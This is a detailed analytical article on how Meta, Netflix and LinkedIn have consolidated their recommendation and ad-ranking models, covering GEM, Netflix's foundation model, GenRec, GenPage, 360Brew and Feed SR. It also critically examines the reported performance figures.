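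Such a layer cannot directly connect a search in March with a purchase in June. Other layers in GEM compare the history with the ad and summarize the history, so events far apart in time can still affect the same prediction. Meta found that the block design preserved quality, which suggests that an old event's relation to the ad matters more than its relation to other old events.

Over 12 months, Meta quadrupled the compute used to train GEM and doubled training efficiency, to 20–25% of the chips' theoretical maximum. This implies that hardware capacity roughly doubled, which fits Meta's statement in January 2026, recalled by Rijo, that it had doubled GEM's GPU cluster.

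### From GEM to the models that serve ads

GEM is too slow and expensive to score every candidate ad live, so Meta transfers GEM's knowledge to the serving models through several methods, which differ in what they transfer.

Distillation, the main method in the first version, passes on only GEM's predictions. LoopFM, introduced with the 2026 version, transfers GEM's internal representations and its memory of a person's past behavior. If someone has spent two weeks comparing running shoes, a predicted 2% chance of a click on one shoe ad contains almost none of that history. A representation of those two weeks could help the serving model judge many other ads. Li and colleagues report that LoopFM and distillation together transfer twice as much as before, with no added compute or delay. They do not say what share of GEM's advantage the serving models now keep, so it could have risen from 20%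 to 40%, for example, or from 40% to 80%.

Solaris allows GEM to do some of its work in advance. Meta calls the technique elastic precomputation, presumably because the amount of advance work can grow or shrink with the compute available. In a hypothetical case, a live model with 50 milliseconds to score 500 ads has 0.1 milliseconds for each. If the system instead spends five seconds beforehand on the 50 ads a person is most likely to be shown, it has 100 milliseconds for each, a thousand times as long. The drawbacks are that ads outside the prepared group don't benefit, and the prepared results don't reflect what the person has done since.

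The serving models have also been growing. In March, Meta (2026) described its Adaptive Ranking Model, which processes a person's long history once per request and reuses the result for every candidate ad. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a related split, in which a heavy model processes user data offline and a light one ranks ads live. These techniques narrow the gap between GEM and the serving models, and could make it practical to run fewer, larger ones.

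Meta also still delivers ads in stages. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results*, lists three systems that Meta credited for recent gains. Andromeda first finds a broad set of possible ads for each person. GEM supplies the knowledge for ranking, and GenRecs matches ads to a person's preferences even when they are too new to have much history. GenRecs is apparently the "Meta Generative Recommender" that the company introduced in the second quarter of 2026, its first generative model for ad retrieval. So although GEM learns from multiple surfaces together, Meta has not merged retrieval and ranking into one model.

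### Testing the 18.9%

Li and colleagues credit GEM with an 18.9% improvement in conversions and a 12% improvement in click-through rate, the share of ad views that lead to a click. But Rijo pointed out that Meta had not given the baseline, the period covered, or how it averaged results across advertisers. It is also unclear whether the figures came from A/B tests or offline evaluation.

Meta's earlier statements give some idea of what the numbers might mean.

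| Announced | Reported gain | What Meta credited |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Conversions: Instagram 5%, Facebook 3% | GEM |
| January 2026 | Facebook ad clicks 3.5%, Instagram conversions more than 1% | A larger GPU cluster for GEM and a new sequence architecture |
| July 2026 | Facebook ad clicks 8.3%, Facebook conversions 15.7% | GEM, sequence learning and user-understanding models |
| August 2026 | Cumulative: Instagram conversions 6%, Facebook conversions 3%, Facebook ad clicks 3.5% | Sequence learning and broader model changes |
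| October 2026 | Conversions 18.9%, click-through rate 12%, across ad surfaces | GEM |
| October 2026 | Conversions for "targeted users" over a year: Facebook 5.8%, Instagram 4.1%, off-site 1.6% | GEM |

The cumulative figures from August look like earlier announcements added together. Instagram's 6% equals the 5% from July 2025 plus the 1% from January 2026, and both Facebook figures repeat earlier ones exactly. If Meta calculated them this way, they leave out the much larger Facebook gains it had announced a week earlier. Meta may also have applied one figure too broadly, since it originally reported the 3% for Facebook Feed rather than for Facebook as a whole.

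The October headline may be a running total too. Multiplying the Facebook gains that Meta announced at different times gives:

clicks: 1.035 × 1.083 = 1.121

conversions: 1.03 × 1.157 = 1.192

These work out to gains of 12.1% and 19.2%, close to the 12% and 18.9% in the headline. The match could easily be a coincidence. The calculation leaves out what Meta announced in April 2026, and it uses Facebook results although the headline covers all ad surfaces. It also treats a rise in clicks as a rise in click-through rate, which is correct only if the number of ads shown stays the same. If the headline figures were calculated this way, though, they credit GEM with gains that Meta earlier attributed to GEM and other systems together.

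The figures for "targeted users" are even harder to interpret. No average of 5.8%, 4.1% and 1.6% can reach 18.9%, so the two sets must measure different things. Li and colleagues present the smaller gains as additional to the larger ones, but they do not define the targeted users, who may be people for whom Meta applied a particular technique. In any case, a 5.8% gain on Facebook over a year seems oddly low compared with the 15.7% that Meta announced for Facebook in July.

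Running totals of test gains also tend to overstate the improvement. A company launches the changes that did well in A/B tests, and some of those did well partly by luck, so the total includes that luck. Two changes tested separately may capture some of the same improvement, which the total then counts twice. More recorded conversions do not always mean more sales. If Meta counts any purchase that follows an ad, a system that gets better at finding people who were about to buy anyway will raise the count.

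Meta's financial results provide only a loose check on GEM's effect. According to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the company showed 14% more ads than a year before, at an average price 12% higher, which together explain its 27% growth in ad revenue. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, named better ad performance as one reason for the higher price, along with economic conditions and exchange rates. Prices would be expected to rise if ads became more effective, but these figures don't show how much of the increase came from GEM.

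GEM has probably improved ad performance meaningfully. Meta has repeatedly reported gains and keeps giving the model more compute, which it would be unlikely to do if internal tests showed little return. The 18.9% is best treated as a company total whose components are unclear. It does not measure the effect of merging, because the 2026 version introduced the single central model together with a new architecture, greater complexity, longer histories and better transfer. Isolating that effect would require comparing the single model with separate models of the same design.

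### Joining ads with organic content

Meta's plans to merge its organic rankers are older than GEM. In March 2024 Tom Alison, the head of Facebook, described a plan for a single model to recommend video across the Facebook app. In October 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set a broader aim of combining the recommendation systems behind Facebook, Instagram and ads. When Meta engineers described GEM the following month, they had a similar goal of building a model that could rank both organic posts and ads.

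Meta already uses much of the same data for ads and organic content. GEM has learned from people's behavior with both since 2025. By mid-2026 Meta had also extended its user-understanding models, which analyze the same two kinds of behavior, and said they improved both the user's experience and advertisers' results. Instagram's surfaces also share information about content. A language model now processes every public post in Reels and Feed and records qualities such as topic and tone. Meta can pass these records to any ranker, so even rankers that remain separate models have a common description of each post.

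A joint model would go further by using the same network to predict how a person will respond to a friend's photo and to a shoe ad. Meta gave its most specific report of progress in July 2026, when Susan Li told investors that the company was building foundation models to power organic and ad recommendations simultaneously, and was also developing recommenders based on language models. She said that, in a first research milestone, Meta had continuously pretrained a large model on recommendation data and the model had followed "healthy scaling laws".

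That is an early result. A good scaling curve suggests that a larger version would learn more, but engineers would still have to adapt the pretrained model to particular predictions. Susan Li didn't mention any A/B test of the model or any surface where it was running. It is also unclear from her wording whether the pretrained model belonged to the joint project, the language-model project or both.

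Organic ranking seems to be converging on a shared design while the products stay separate. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta launched a new ranking architecture for Reels on Instagram that uses deeper user histories and raised sessions by 0.15%. Meta then began bringing the architecture to Feed and reported similar early results. Reusing a design spreads an improvement quickly, but Reels and Feed could still have separately trained models.

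The same pattern appears in accounts of Meta's next earnings call, on October 21, 2026. 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), a Chinese financial site's abridged and AI-assisted translation, reports improvements product by product. Instagram Reels had begun scoring a group of videos as a sequence instead of individually, and a separate relevance update had raised viewing time by more than 4%. Facebook had finished launching generative retrieval worldwide for Feed and Reels. That system covered about half of Reels traffic and a quarter of the Feed content not from friends, and raised Reels viewing time by 1%.

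Of these launches, Facebook's shared approach to retrieval is the closest to Alison's plan, but it applies to the stage that finds candidates and may use more than one trained model. None of the launches combines Facebook with Instagram, or organic content with ads. Meta's detailed account of GEM, published eight days before the call, also describes it as a model for ads. As of late 2026, the joint model is best described as announced research with an encouraging first result, not a deployed system.

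AI may also weaken one reason for merging, which is to save the time engineers spend tuning each ranker by hand. Meta reported in July that AI agents were testing ranking changes and producing a growing number of launches. In October, Zuckerberg described tests in which Muse Wonder, Meta's most capable language model, improved the recommendation and ads systems on its own. If agents can maintain hundreds of rankers cheaply, saving engineers' time would matter less, and the case for a joint model would depend more on whether it predicts behavior better.

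## What has Netflix merged?

Netflix started with the titles it recommends to members, whereas Meta built its central model for ads. Many of Netflix's rankers now draw on a single model of members' behavior, and one ranker handles both search and some recommendations. Netflix has also tested two systems that would merge more of the remaining rankers: GenPage, for the home page, and GenRec, for several surfaces.

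### Many models behind one home page

Netflix had separate rankers for the rows and titles on its main home page. It also has to fill a search page, a children's home page and a mobile feed, and its catalog now includes games, live events and podcasts as well as films and series. Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GenRec* that adding a content type or a surface still often took substantial work on features, model design and testing.

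Feng traces the central model to about 2021, when engineers asked whether Netflix could learn about each member in one place instead of separately for every use. They hypothesized that recommendations would improve with more data and larger transformers, as language models had, and that an improvement to a shared model would spread to every surface that used it. When Feng described the model publicly in 2025, Netflix had been adding it to its recommendation systems for about a year and a half.

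### How the central model learns

Netflix calls the central model its foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. Its input is a member's history across surfaces, with one token per event. Each token combines when the event happened, where it happened (the country, device, page and row) and what the member did (the title, the action and how long it lasted). For example, a single token can record that someone watched 50 minutes of a Korean drama on a television after finding it in a row of trending titles.

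During training, the model processes the events in order and assigns a probability to each title that might come next. The basic loss is:

loss = −log(probability given to the title the member actually played)

The loss is 4.6 if the model gave that title a 1% chance and 2.3 if it gave it a 10% chance. Engineers can also train the model to predict other parts of the next event, such as the device or the viewing time. The network's internal state after the last event serves as the member's embedding.

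One round of pretraining covers 2 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya, 2026). To reduce computation, the model compares the correct title with only a random 1% of the others.

Predicting only the next title causes a problem when Netflix stores predictions for later use. Someone who has just finished the first film of a trilogy may well watch the second one tonight, so recommending it tomorrow would be useless. Netflix therefore also trains the model on several future titles, with weights that fall over time:

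loss = −Σ wᵢ × log(probability of title i)

wᵢ = rᵢ × 2^(−hours until the member plays title i)

The reward rᵢ can reflect watch time or whether the member finished the title. With equal rewards, a title played two hours later counts a quarter as much as one played immediately.

Xu and colleagues tested this on three types of prediction. They measured accuracy by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which gives 1 point if the title the member chose was first on the list, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, then averages the points.

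| Type of prediction | MRR lost when predictions are 48 hours old | Effect of training on five future titles: 48-hour-old predictions | Effect of training on five future titles: live predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term taste | 4% at most | +22.1% | +19.6% |
| Short-term engagement | 41% | +27.8% | Worse |
| Behavior driven by timing or availability | 18% | +27.9% | Worse |

The improvement in two-day-old predictions is surprising, because the formula gives a title played 24 hours later only about one 17-millionth the weight of one played immediately. The benefit probably comes from spreading probability over several suitable titles instead of concentrating it on one that the member may already have watched. The next title is still the better target for live predictions of short-term engagement.

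New titles have no viewing history from which to learn an embedding, so Netflix gives every title a second description based on text, labels written by people and a graph of relationships between titles. During training, Netflix randomly hides the learned embedding about as often as the live system encounters unfamiliar titles, so the model learns to work from the description alone.

### What scale added

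Netflix increased the main network from 2 million to 1 billion parameters, not counting the embedding tables and output layers. Xu and colleagues ran the large version on real requests from a million users for a week without showing anyone its results. Compared with the small version, it raised MRR by 22.5% for long-term taste, 11.3% for short-term engagement and 7.4% for behavior driven by timing. For titles missing from the model's vocabulary, the gain was 28.1%.

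The large version also had the new training target and the new treatment of unfamiliar titles, so size does not explain all of the difference. The comparison also does not measure the benefit of sharing, because both versions are shared models. Xu and colleagues also report positive results from several A/B tests of systems that use the model, but give no effect sizes.

A separate experiment changed only the size of the network. Xu and colleagues fitted the results with this curve, in which N is the number of parameters:

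MRR = ceiling − (N / N₀)^(−a)

The fitted accuracy ceiling was 0.604 for short-term engagement, and the largest models were already close to it. The ceiling for long-term taste was lower, at 0.311, but left more room for improvement relative to current accuracy. A bigger central model would therefore help some surfaces much more than others.

### Three ways to use the central model

Other recommendation systems at Netflix use the foundation model in three ways, which ZenML describes in its summary of the company's own account.

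| Method | What the other system receives | Cost | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored embeddings | Lists of numbers describing members and titles | Low | Usually updated once a day |
| Component inside the ranker | The network itself, as part of a larger ranker | A larger, slower ranker with more inputs to prepare | Includes the latest actions available to the ranker |
| Fine-tuning | A copy adapted to one product | Another model and data pipeline to maintain | Depends on how often the team updates and runs the copy |

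For stored embeddings, Netflix retrains the foundation model from scratch every month and fine-tunes it every day. It then recomputes the embeddings in bulk and places them in a central store. Each monthly retraining starts from random weights, so a high value in one position might go with a taste for comedies in one version and documentaries in the next. A ranker trained on the old embeddings would therefore give wrong results with the new ones.

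Zielnicki and Hsiao (2025), in *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization*, solve this by mapping each new set of embeddings into a standard space. The central step, known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, is to find the rotation or reflection Q that brings the new embeddings X as close as possible to the reference embeddings Y:

minimize ‖XQ − Y‖², with QᵀQ = I

Applying the same Q to members and titles leaves the match between them unchanged, because (uQ) · (vQ) = u · v for any member u and title v, so the correction loses no information. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) explains that the store also keeps old versions, so a team can switch back at once if a new one makes its recommendations worse.

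Stored embeddings are the easiest way to start using the foundation model, but the delay between updates can make predictions less accurate. In the test by Xu and colleagues, predictions of short-term engagement lost 31% of their MRR after a day. A ranker that combines stored embeddings with fresher information should lose less. Netflix has also built a system that updates embeddings during a visit, though it can't handle very large models.

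Putting the network inside a ranker avoids the delay and lets the ranker's team fine-tune the network while training the ranker. Netflix runs the network only once per request to limit the extra computation. ZenML describes this method as best for important uses where better recommendations justify that computation.

With fine-tuning, a team adapts the whole model and uses it directly. The model for a "Trending Now" row, for example, might give more weight to recent viewing of popular titles. A team can start a new product this way without months of work on features, but each adapted copy adds another model. A central model can therefore centralize learning while the number of rankers stays the same or grows.

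### UniCoRn, a single ranker for search and recommendations

UniCoRn replaced separate rankers for search results, the suggestions members see before they type, and "More Like This", which lists titles similar to one the member has selected. By 2024 it was running on all three surfaces and some others.

The model receives the member's identity, the query, the country, the selected title or game, and the name of the task. It also receives features such as how often people who typed a query clicked on a candidate. It uses these inputs to estimate the probability that the member will engage positively with the candidate.

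Each surface lacks some of these inputs. Search has no selected title, so Bhattacharya and colleagues leave that input empty. "More Like This" has no query, so they use the selected title's name as the query. If a member selects *The Crown*, the model receives "the crown", and what it has learned from searches for that name can help it find similar titles.

Bhattacharya and colleagues report that every task performed as well or better after merging, but they don't give the size of the gains. Their numerical results are for full personalization, which improved UniCoRn's offline accuracy by 7% for search and 10% for a recommendation task compared with a version that ignored individual tastes.

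Netflix introduced that personalization gradually because search has a tight time limit. It first grouped similar members so it could store one set of results for each group and query. Later it added predictions from a separate recommendation model. Finally, it placed a pretrained model of members and titles inside UniCoRn and fine-tuned the two together.

### GenRec and the in-house language model

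GenRec uses a language model to rank titles. The model takes as input a text description of the member's history and current situation, instead of the thousands of engineered features that Netflix's existing ranker uses.

Netflix trains the model in two phases. It first adapts an open-source language model to its catalog and its members' behavior. Several applications, including some outside recommendation, share the resulting model, according to ZenML's *LLM-Native Recommendation System at Scale*. Netflix then trains the model specifically for ranking, and repeats this second phase more often than the first to keep up with new titles and changing tastes. The second phase raised offline ranking accuracy by 35–50% over a fresh first-phase model. Two weeks later the advantage had grown to about 80%, partly because the first-phase model was out of date.

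Netflix added an output layer to its language model that scores the whole catalog at once and can choose only titles in it. Writing out recommendations word by word would be slow and might produce titles that don't exist. Scoring every title is practical because the catalog is small compared with a social network's. The United States catalog had about 7,000 titles in October 2025, according to *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025). Netflix also shortened the written histories from about 5,000 tokens to 1,700, which cut serving costs to roughly a third with almost no loss of accuracy.

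In offline tests, GenRec's MRR was 1.6% higher than the existing ranker's. Its second phase used about a fortieth as many labeled examples as the existing ranker, not counting the data used to adapt the language model in the first phase. In a four-week A/B test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, GenRec raised the main online metric by 0.006%. That gain is statistically significant but very small, so the stronger argument for GenRec is that it matched a mature ranker with much less manual engineering.

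GenRec can serve several surfaces, and its input specifies which one. Netflix tested it on several surfaces where recommendations are computed in advance. Li and colleagues do not identify those surfaces or report a full launch, and they describe GenRec as a first step.

### Merging the home page's rankers

GenPage uses one transformer to choose both the rows and the titles in them. It generates the page from top to bottom, producing a token for each row and then tokens for its titles, so each choice can depend on what is already on the page. Software blocks any token that would break a rule, such as a drama in a comedy row.

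In a 14-day A/B test, the best version of GenPage raised the engagement metric that Netflix uses for launch decisions by 0.24% and cut response time by 20%. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gain as one of the largest from an algorithm in recent years. GenPage merges decisions within one surface and still selects from the rows and titles that the old system supplied, so the result does not show that learning across surfaces helps. GenPage's main network has about 200 million parameters, and Netflix trained it from scratch instead of adapting the foundation model.

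Richer information about members helped GenPage more than a larger network did. Making the network 7.5 times larger reduced error on the training objective by about 1.3%, while successive additions and improvements to the input reduced it by about 6.9%. GenPage changed the mix of new and established titles, and of series and films, in ways Netflix had not intended. Wang and colleagues suspect that more precise personalization exposed parts of the older reward system that no longer fit.

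### What the rankers aim for

Members pay a flat fee to watch any title, so Netflix earns no extra subscription revenue when they watch more. It benefits when they keep subscribing. But cancellations come too late and too rarely to guide each recommendation, so the recommender uses plays and thumbs ratings as proxies for long-term retention, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026).

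GenPage and GenRec refine these proxies with rewards. GenPage's training gives a higher reward for a series someone watches in one night than for a film they watch for ten minutes, and a negative reward for a title they abandon. GenRec's training gives more weight to viewing that tends to precede a return visit, wider exploration of the catalog or sustained engagement. Other rewards serve business goals, such as the balance between films, games and live events. These targets reflect longer-term behavior than clicks do, but they still treat heavy viewing as evidence of satisfaction.

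The contrast with an advertising business is also incomplete, because Netflix sells ads and uses AI to personalize them (Lazzaro, 2026, *How Netflix is using AI to personalize streaming*). Longer viewing can bring in revenue directly where Netflix shows ads.

### Which rankers are still separate

Ads have their own models. In *Netflix AI Platform*, Maknikar (2026) lists ad pricing, ad placement, and the prediction of ad views and clicks separately from personalization. Neither GenRec nor GenPage ranks ads. Separate models also choose the artwork for each title, using embeddings from the central store. GenPage leaves personalized artwork to a future extension.

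Search and the home page still have different rankers too, since UniCoRn handles search and GenPage covers only the home page. GenRec could eventually bring more surfaces together, but Netflix has so far reported only a test. In November 2026 Netflix added another surface, AI Discover, a TV app feature that uses AI to help subscribers choose what to watch, according to *Netflix Adds AI Recommendation Option to TV App* (Cobb, 2026).

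## Did LinkedIn replace its rankers with one language model?

LinkedIn's papers indicate that it has not replaced its rankers with one language model. In January 2025 its engineers described 360Brew, a prototype they hoped would handle ranking across the whole site. The systems LinkedIn has since described as live are separate models for the feed, search, ads and notifications. The feed and search rely partly on language models, but these are far smaller than 360Brew.

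### How 360Brew works

360Brew has 150 billion parameters and takes ordinary text as its input, where most rankers take engineered features and item embeddings. An invented prompt for job recommendations might contain these parts:

| Part of the prompt | Invented text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Use the member's profile and past activity to predict whether the member will apply for the job at the end. |
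| Profile | Pediatric nurse in Leeds, eight years of experience |
| Past activity | Applied: school nurse, Leeds. Viewed: clinic manager, York. Dismissed: hospital nurse, London. |
| Question | Will the member apply for this job: community nurse, Leeds? |

The model gives every possible next word a raw score, and engineers can turn the scores for "yes" and "no" into a probability:

P(yes) = e^(score for yes) / (e^(score for yes) + e^(score for no))

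Scores of 1 for "yes" and 3 for "no" give "yes" a probability of about 12%. To rank feed posts instead of jobs, an engineer changes the prompt text without changing the network. The model also adapts to each person through the prompt, by picking up patterns from their past activity. A sample prompt from Firooz and Sanjabi includes an instruction to give 30% weight to the match between profile and job and 70% to past activity. They do not test whether the model follows such percentages, so it is unclear how much control the instruction provides.

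LinkedIn's team built 360Brew from Mixtral 8x22, an openly available language model. They trained it further on profiles, job descriptions and posts, and on records of what members outside the European Union did on more than five surfaces. After nine months, they tested it on more than 30 prediction tasks across more than eight surfaces. In offline tests, it was about as accurate as LinkedIn's production models or better. Those models were specialized rankers that separate teams had developed over several years.

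The comparison favored 360Brew in one respect, because the production models had to respond within a fraction of a second, while the 150-billion-parameter model had no time limit in the offline test. In production, LinkedIn could benefit only from whatever part of the advantage remained after shrinking the model.

Firooz and Sanjabi called 360Brew a "pre-production" model. Their paper has been marked as withdrawn from the public archive arXiv since August 2025. The web page for a 2025 talk they gave describes the withdrawal notice as related to licensing. A licensing problem would not make the results wrong, but the paper was also unfinished. Its third version still said that more details were coming on the training data and other topics.

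### Results on unseen surfaces

The most ambitious claim was that 360Brew could rank items on surfaces absent from its training data. Firooz and Sanjabi tested it on four tasks across four such surfaces, and it performed as well as or better than the production models built for those tasks. If that result held in live use, LinkedIn could launch a new surface by writing a prompt.

"Unseen" here means only that the training data left out those surfaces. The same members may have appeared in data from other surfaces, and the prompts could still include what a member had recently done on the new one. The test therefore suggests that the model can apply general patterns of behavior to a new kind of item, but not that it can work without behavioral data. The test also covered only four offline tasks, which is a small sample.

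360Brew's lead over the production models was largest for members with little recorded activity, and it widened as the researchers cut the maximum history from 100 interactions to five. Sanjabi attributed this to the general knowledge a language model gains in its original training. Such a model could predict that a pediatric nurse who had never clicked on anything might read a post about vaccines. 360Brew also lost less accuracy than the production models as the test data moved further from the training period.

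A later experiment at LinkedIn gives some reason for caution about transfer between tasks. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model trained to judge whether a person's profile matched a search query. When used to predict whether the searcher would follow the person, the model had an AUC of 0.494, no better than guessing. Training on searchers' actual behavior raised it to 0.815. The model was far smaller than 360Brew and had no information about the searcher, so this is not a direct test of 360Brew's claim, but it does show that a model can match texts well and still fail to predict what people will do.

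### The model that ranks the feed

LinkedIn's current feed ranker is called Feed SR, short for Feed Sequential Recommender. Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, report that it had served most of the feed's traffic for more than three months. It is a transformer whose tokens stand for posts and actions instead of words. The input is a list of up to 1,000 posts that LinkedIn showed the member in the feed during the past year, each followed by what the member did:

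post 1, action 1, post 2, action 2, …, post 1,000, action 1,000

LinkedIn adds the candidates, typically 512 posts, to the end of this list and scores them all in one pass. Each candidate's score depends on the history but not on the other candidates. Because Feed SR processes the history once instead of 512 times, it uses about 30% less energy per scored item than the ranker it replaced. Feed SR's predictions then go into a value formula, as the old ranker's did.

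In A/B tests, Feed SR raised time spent by 2.10% and the number of likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%. The gains were largest among the most active members, and new members showed no significant change.

The long history allowed LinkedIn to drop about 80% of the features that engineers had built for the old ranker. It still needed some features, such as a post's popularity, which does not appear in any one member's history. Including popularity improved AUC for predicting a long look at a post by 2.5%. Counts of past contact between the member and the post's author also helped.

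A language model plays a minor role in Feed SR. LinkedIn uses a fine-tuned 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model, to turn each member's profile into an embedding, which it refreshes daily. The embeddings improved AUC by more than 2% for members with fewer than ten past actions.

Before building Feed SR, LinkedIn tried using a language model as the feed ranker. The system wrote out each candidate's features as text, asked the model a question such as whether the member would click, and used the score for "yes". This is the same approach as 360Brew, although Hertel and colleagues do not name 360Brew and give Llama 3, not Mixtral, as their example of a starting model. The system's early offline results were promising, but it never outperformed the existing ranker online.

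This ranker did well on posts from outside the member's network. It struggled with posts from connections, because engineers found it hard to express the strength of a relationship in a prompt. The ranker also made poor use of numbers such as like counts.

Text histories also required a lot of computation. If each post takes 300 tokens to describe, a history of 100 posts needs 30,000 tokens, compared with 200 in Feed SR. The number of comparisons in a standard transformer grows with the square of the length, so a history 150 times as long requires 22,500 times as many comparisons.

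### A language model for finding posts

LinkedIn gives a language model a larger role in feed retrieval. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed Using Causal Language Models* (Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 3 to produce embeddings. One prompt describes a member's profile and the posts they have engaged with, and another describes a post's text, author and popularity. The same network processes both, and its internal states are averaged over each prompt's tokens to give one embedding for the member and one for the post. Training matches members with posts they engaged with, as it does for Instagram's Explore page.

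LinkedIn runs the language model in the background, computing the embeddings within about a minute for a new post and within 30 minutes after new activity. Only the search for nearby embeddings happens while a member waits, and it takes less than 50 milliseconds.

To test the retrieval model offline, Ramanujam and colleagues measured what share of the final ranker's top choices also appeared in its top ten. The share was 24% for LLaMA 3 before fine-tuning and 42% afterwards. This measures agreement between two stages of the system, so the retrieval model would score higher if it copied the ranker's mistakes.

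LinkedIn also had trouble with numbers in its prompts. When the prompts contained raw popularity counts, the match between a member and a post had almost no correlation with the post's popularity (−0.004). Adding popularity as a percentage raised the correlation to 0.116 and improved the offline score by about 16%. ByteByteGo's *How LinkedIn Feed Uses LLMs to Serve 1.3 Billion Users* credits both gains to the way LinkedIn wrote the numbers. But LinkedIn also cut every post to its first 60 tokens in the same experiment, which may explain some of the improvement.

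The A/B test changed only the retrieval stage. The number of members who reacted, commented, reposted or looked at a post for a long time on a given day rose by 0.2%, and revenue rose by 0.8%. Among members with few connections and few posts to choose from, such interactions rose by 1.17% and revenue by 3.29%. 360Brew had also done best where LinkedIn knew little about a member, so this advantage of language models seems real and seems to hold in live use.

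The system in this test retrieved suggested posts from outside the member's network. Most posts that people saw in the feed came from their connections, and Ramanujam and colleagues were still exploring language-model embeddings for those. LinkedIn may have extended the system since then, because ByteByteGo reports that the system replaced five retrieval systems, including an index of activity in the member's network.

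### Why marketers credit 360Brew

Many marketing sites nevertheless say that 360Brew runs the feed. Dodaro, in *How LinkedIn's 360Brew Algorithm is Redefining What Works on The Platform*, writes that it replaced LinkedIn's entire system for ranking content. LinkedGrow's *Reverse-Engineering LinkedIn's 360Brew From Their Engineering Blog* describes a 150-billion-parameter model built on LLaMA 3. This description confuses 360Brew, which was built on Mixtral, with a LLaMA 3 retrieval model one-fiftieth its size.

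LinkedIn's own wording may have encouraged the confusion. A LinkedIn announcement quoted by Social Media Today promised a "new advanced ranking system, powered by LLMs and GPUs", which a reader could easily take to mean that a language model ranks the posts. ByteByteGo's account of LinkedIn's engineering describes a language model that retrieves posts and a separate "Generative Recommender" that ranks them. This recommender closely matches Feed SR, including in its use of a history of about 1,000 posts and its scoring of all candidates together.

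*The Unofficial LinkedIn Algorithm Guide*, which Trust Insights publishes for marketers, named 360Brew as the ranking engine in 2025. The March 2026 edition names the Generative Recommender, or Feed SR, instead.

No LinkedIn source appears to confirm that 360Brew runs the feed, and the paper by Hertel and colleagues contradicts the claim for most of the traffic. Other models could rank the rest, but LinkedIn has not described a descendant of 360Brew that does so.

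### Making language models cheap enough to run live

Storing 150 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes 300 gigabytes, nearly four times the memory of an Nvidia H100 GPU. In their talk, Firooz and Sanjabi described three main ways to shrink the model:

- **Distillation in stages.** A large teacher trained a model with 8 billion parameters, which trained one with 3 billion, which trained one with 1 billion. This worked better than going straight from 150 billion to 1 billion. Training a small model without a large teacher also gave worse results.
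- **Gradual pruning.** Pruning removes parts of a network that contribute little. The team removed a small part, used distillation to recover the lost accuracy, and repeated the process. This caused almost no loss, while removing a lot at once reduced quality by up to 1%.
- **Quantization.** This means storing numbers with fewer bits. The team used 8 bits for much of the model but kept 32 bits for the final layer, which produces the scores.

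The final layer needs the extra precision because a ranker has to distinguish between nearly equal candidates. In one common 16-bit format, a raw score near −3.9, which corresponds to a probability of about 2%, can change only in steps of about 0.016, so posts with probabilities of 2.00% and 2.01% would get the same score.

Together with other changes, such as scoring up to 500 candidates in one pass, these methods cut response time to one-seventh and let each GPU handle 30 times as many requests. Firooz and Sanjabi did not report a launch.

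LinkedIn's job and people search provides the clearest evidence that the company can run a language model as a live ranker. The job-search ranker has to score 3.15 million items per second, according to *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025). Dividing that figure by the speeds that Borisyuk and colleagues measured on one H100 gives a rough estimate of how many H100s are needed. The table shows ranking quality as NDCG, which gives more weight to the top positions and reaches 1 when the results are in the ideal order.

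| Version of the job ranker | Items per second per GPU | Ranking quality | GPUs for 3.15 million items per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full job descriptions | 290 | 0.943 | About 10,900 |
| Summaries and a pruned model | 2,200 | 0.922 | About 1,430 |
| A few embeddings in place of each description | 22,000 | 0.924 | About 143 |

The actual number of GPUs will differ. LinkedIn reuses stored scores for more than half of its scoring requests and scores fewer candidates at busy times, but it also needs spare capacity.

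The first large reduction in computation came from shortening the input. The median job description is 900 tokens long, so LinkedIn had a larger language model write short summaries in advance. Engineers also pruned the ranker from 600 million to 375 million parameters. The last version in the table uses MixLM, which replaces each description with a few precomputed embeddings. *MixLM* (2025) reports that long prompts had previously kept language-model ranking to a limited share of job-search traffic. Borisyuk and colleagues later reported using MixLM in production. The 76-fold gain in speed came with a loss of about 2% in ranking quality.

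Search suits a language model better than the feed does, because the member writes a query and much of the task is to match its meaning. Even so, a model that read only the query and the job description predicted clicks about 6% less accurately than LinkedIn's older ranker. It outperformed the older ranker only after engineers added the searcher's profile and past activity.

LinkedIn reports that the new search system improved ranking quality by 7.73% for jobs and more than 10% for people, and cut poor matches among the top ten jobs by 47%. These figures probably overstate the gains somewhat, because the language model that LinkedIn uses to grade relevance, which has 8 billion parameters, also produced grades that guided the ranker's training. The model's grades agree fairly well with human judgments, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. LinkedIn also attributes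 a rise of more than 1.2% in daily active users to the search system. That figure does not depend on the grader, but Borisyuk and colleagues do not describe the comparison behind it.

### Do other surfaces share the feed's model?

LinkedIn's search rankers are separate from Feed SR and appear to be separate from each other. Borisyuk and colleagues call their ranker "unified" because it predicts both relevance and members' actions. Job search and people search use the same general method but different training data and targets. The job model predicts actions such as applying for or dismissing a job, and the people model predicts actions such as connecting or sending a message.

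LinkedIn scores ads with a different model from the one it uses for ordinary posts, even when both appear in the feed. *CADET* (Pardoe, Daftary and colleagues, 2026) describes a click-prediction model that serves most of the traffic for sponsored posts on the home feed. In an A/B test, it raised the click rate by 11.04% compared with LinkedIn's previous ad model. Like Feed SR, it uses a sequence of items and actions, and the two papers share some authors, but LinkedIn trained CADET on ads and ad clicks.

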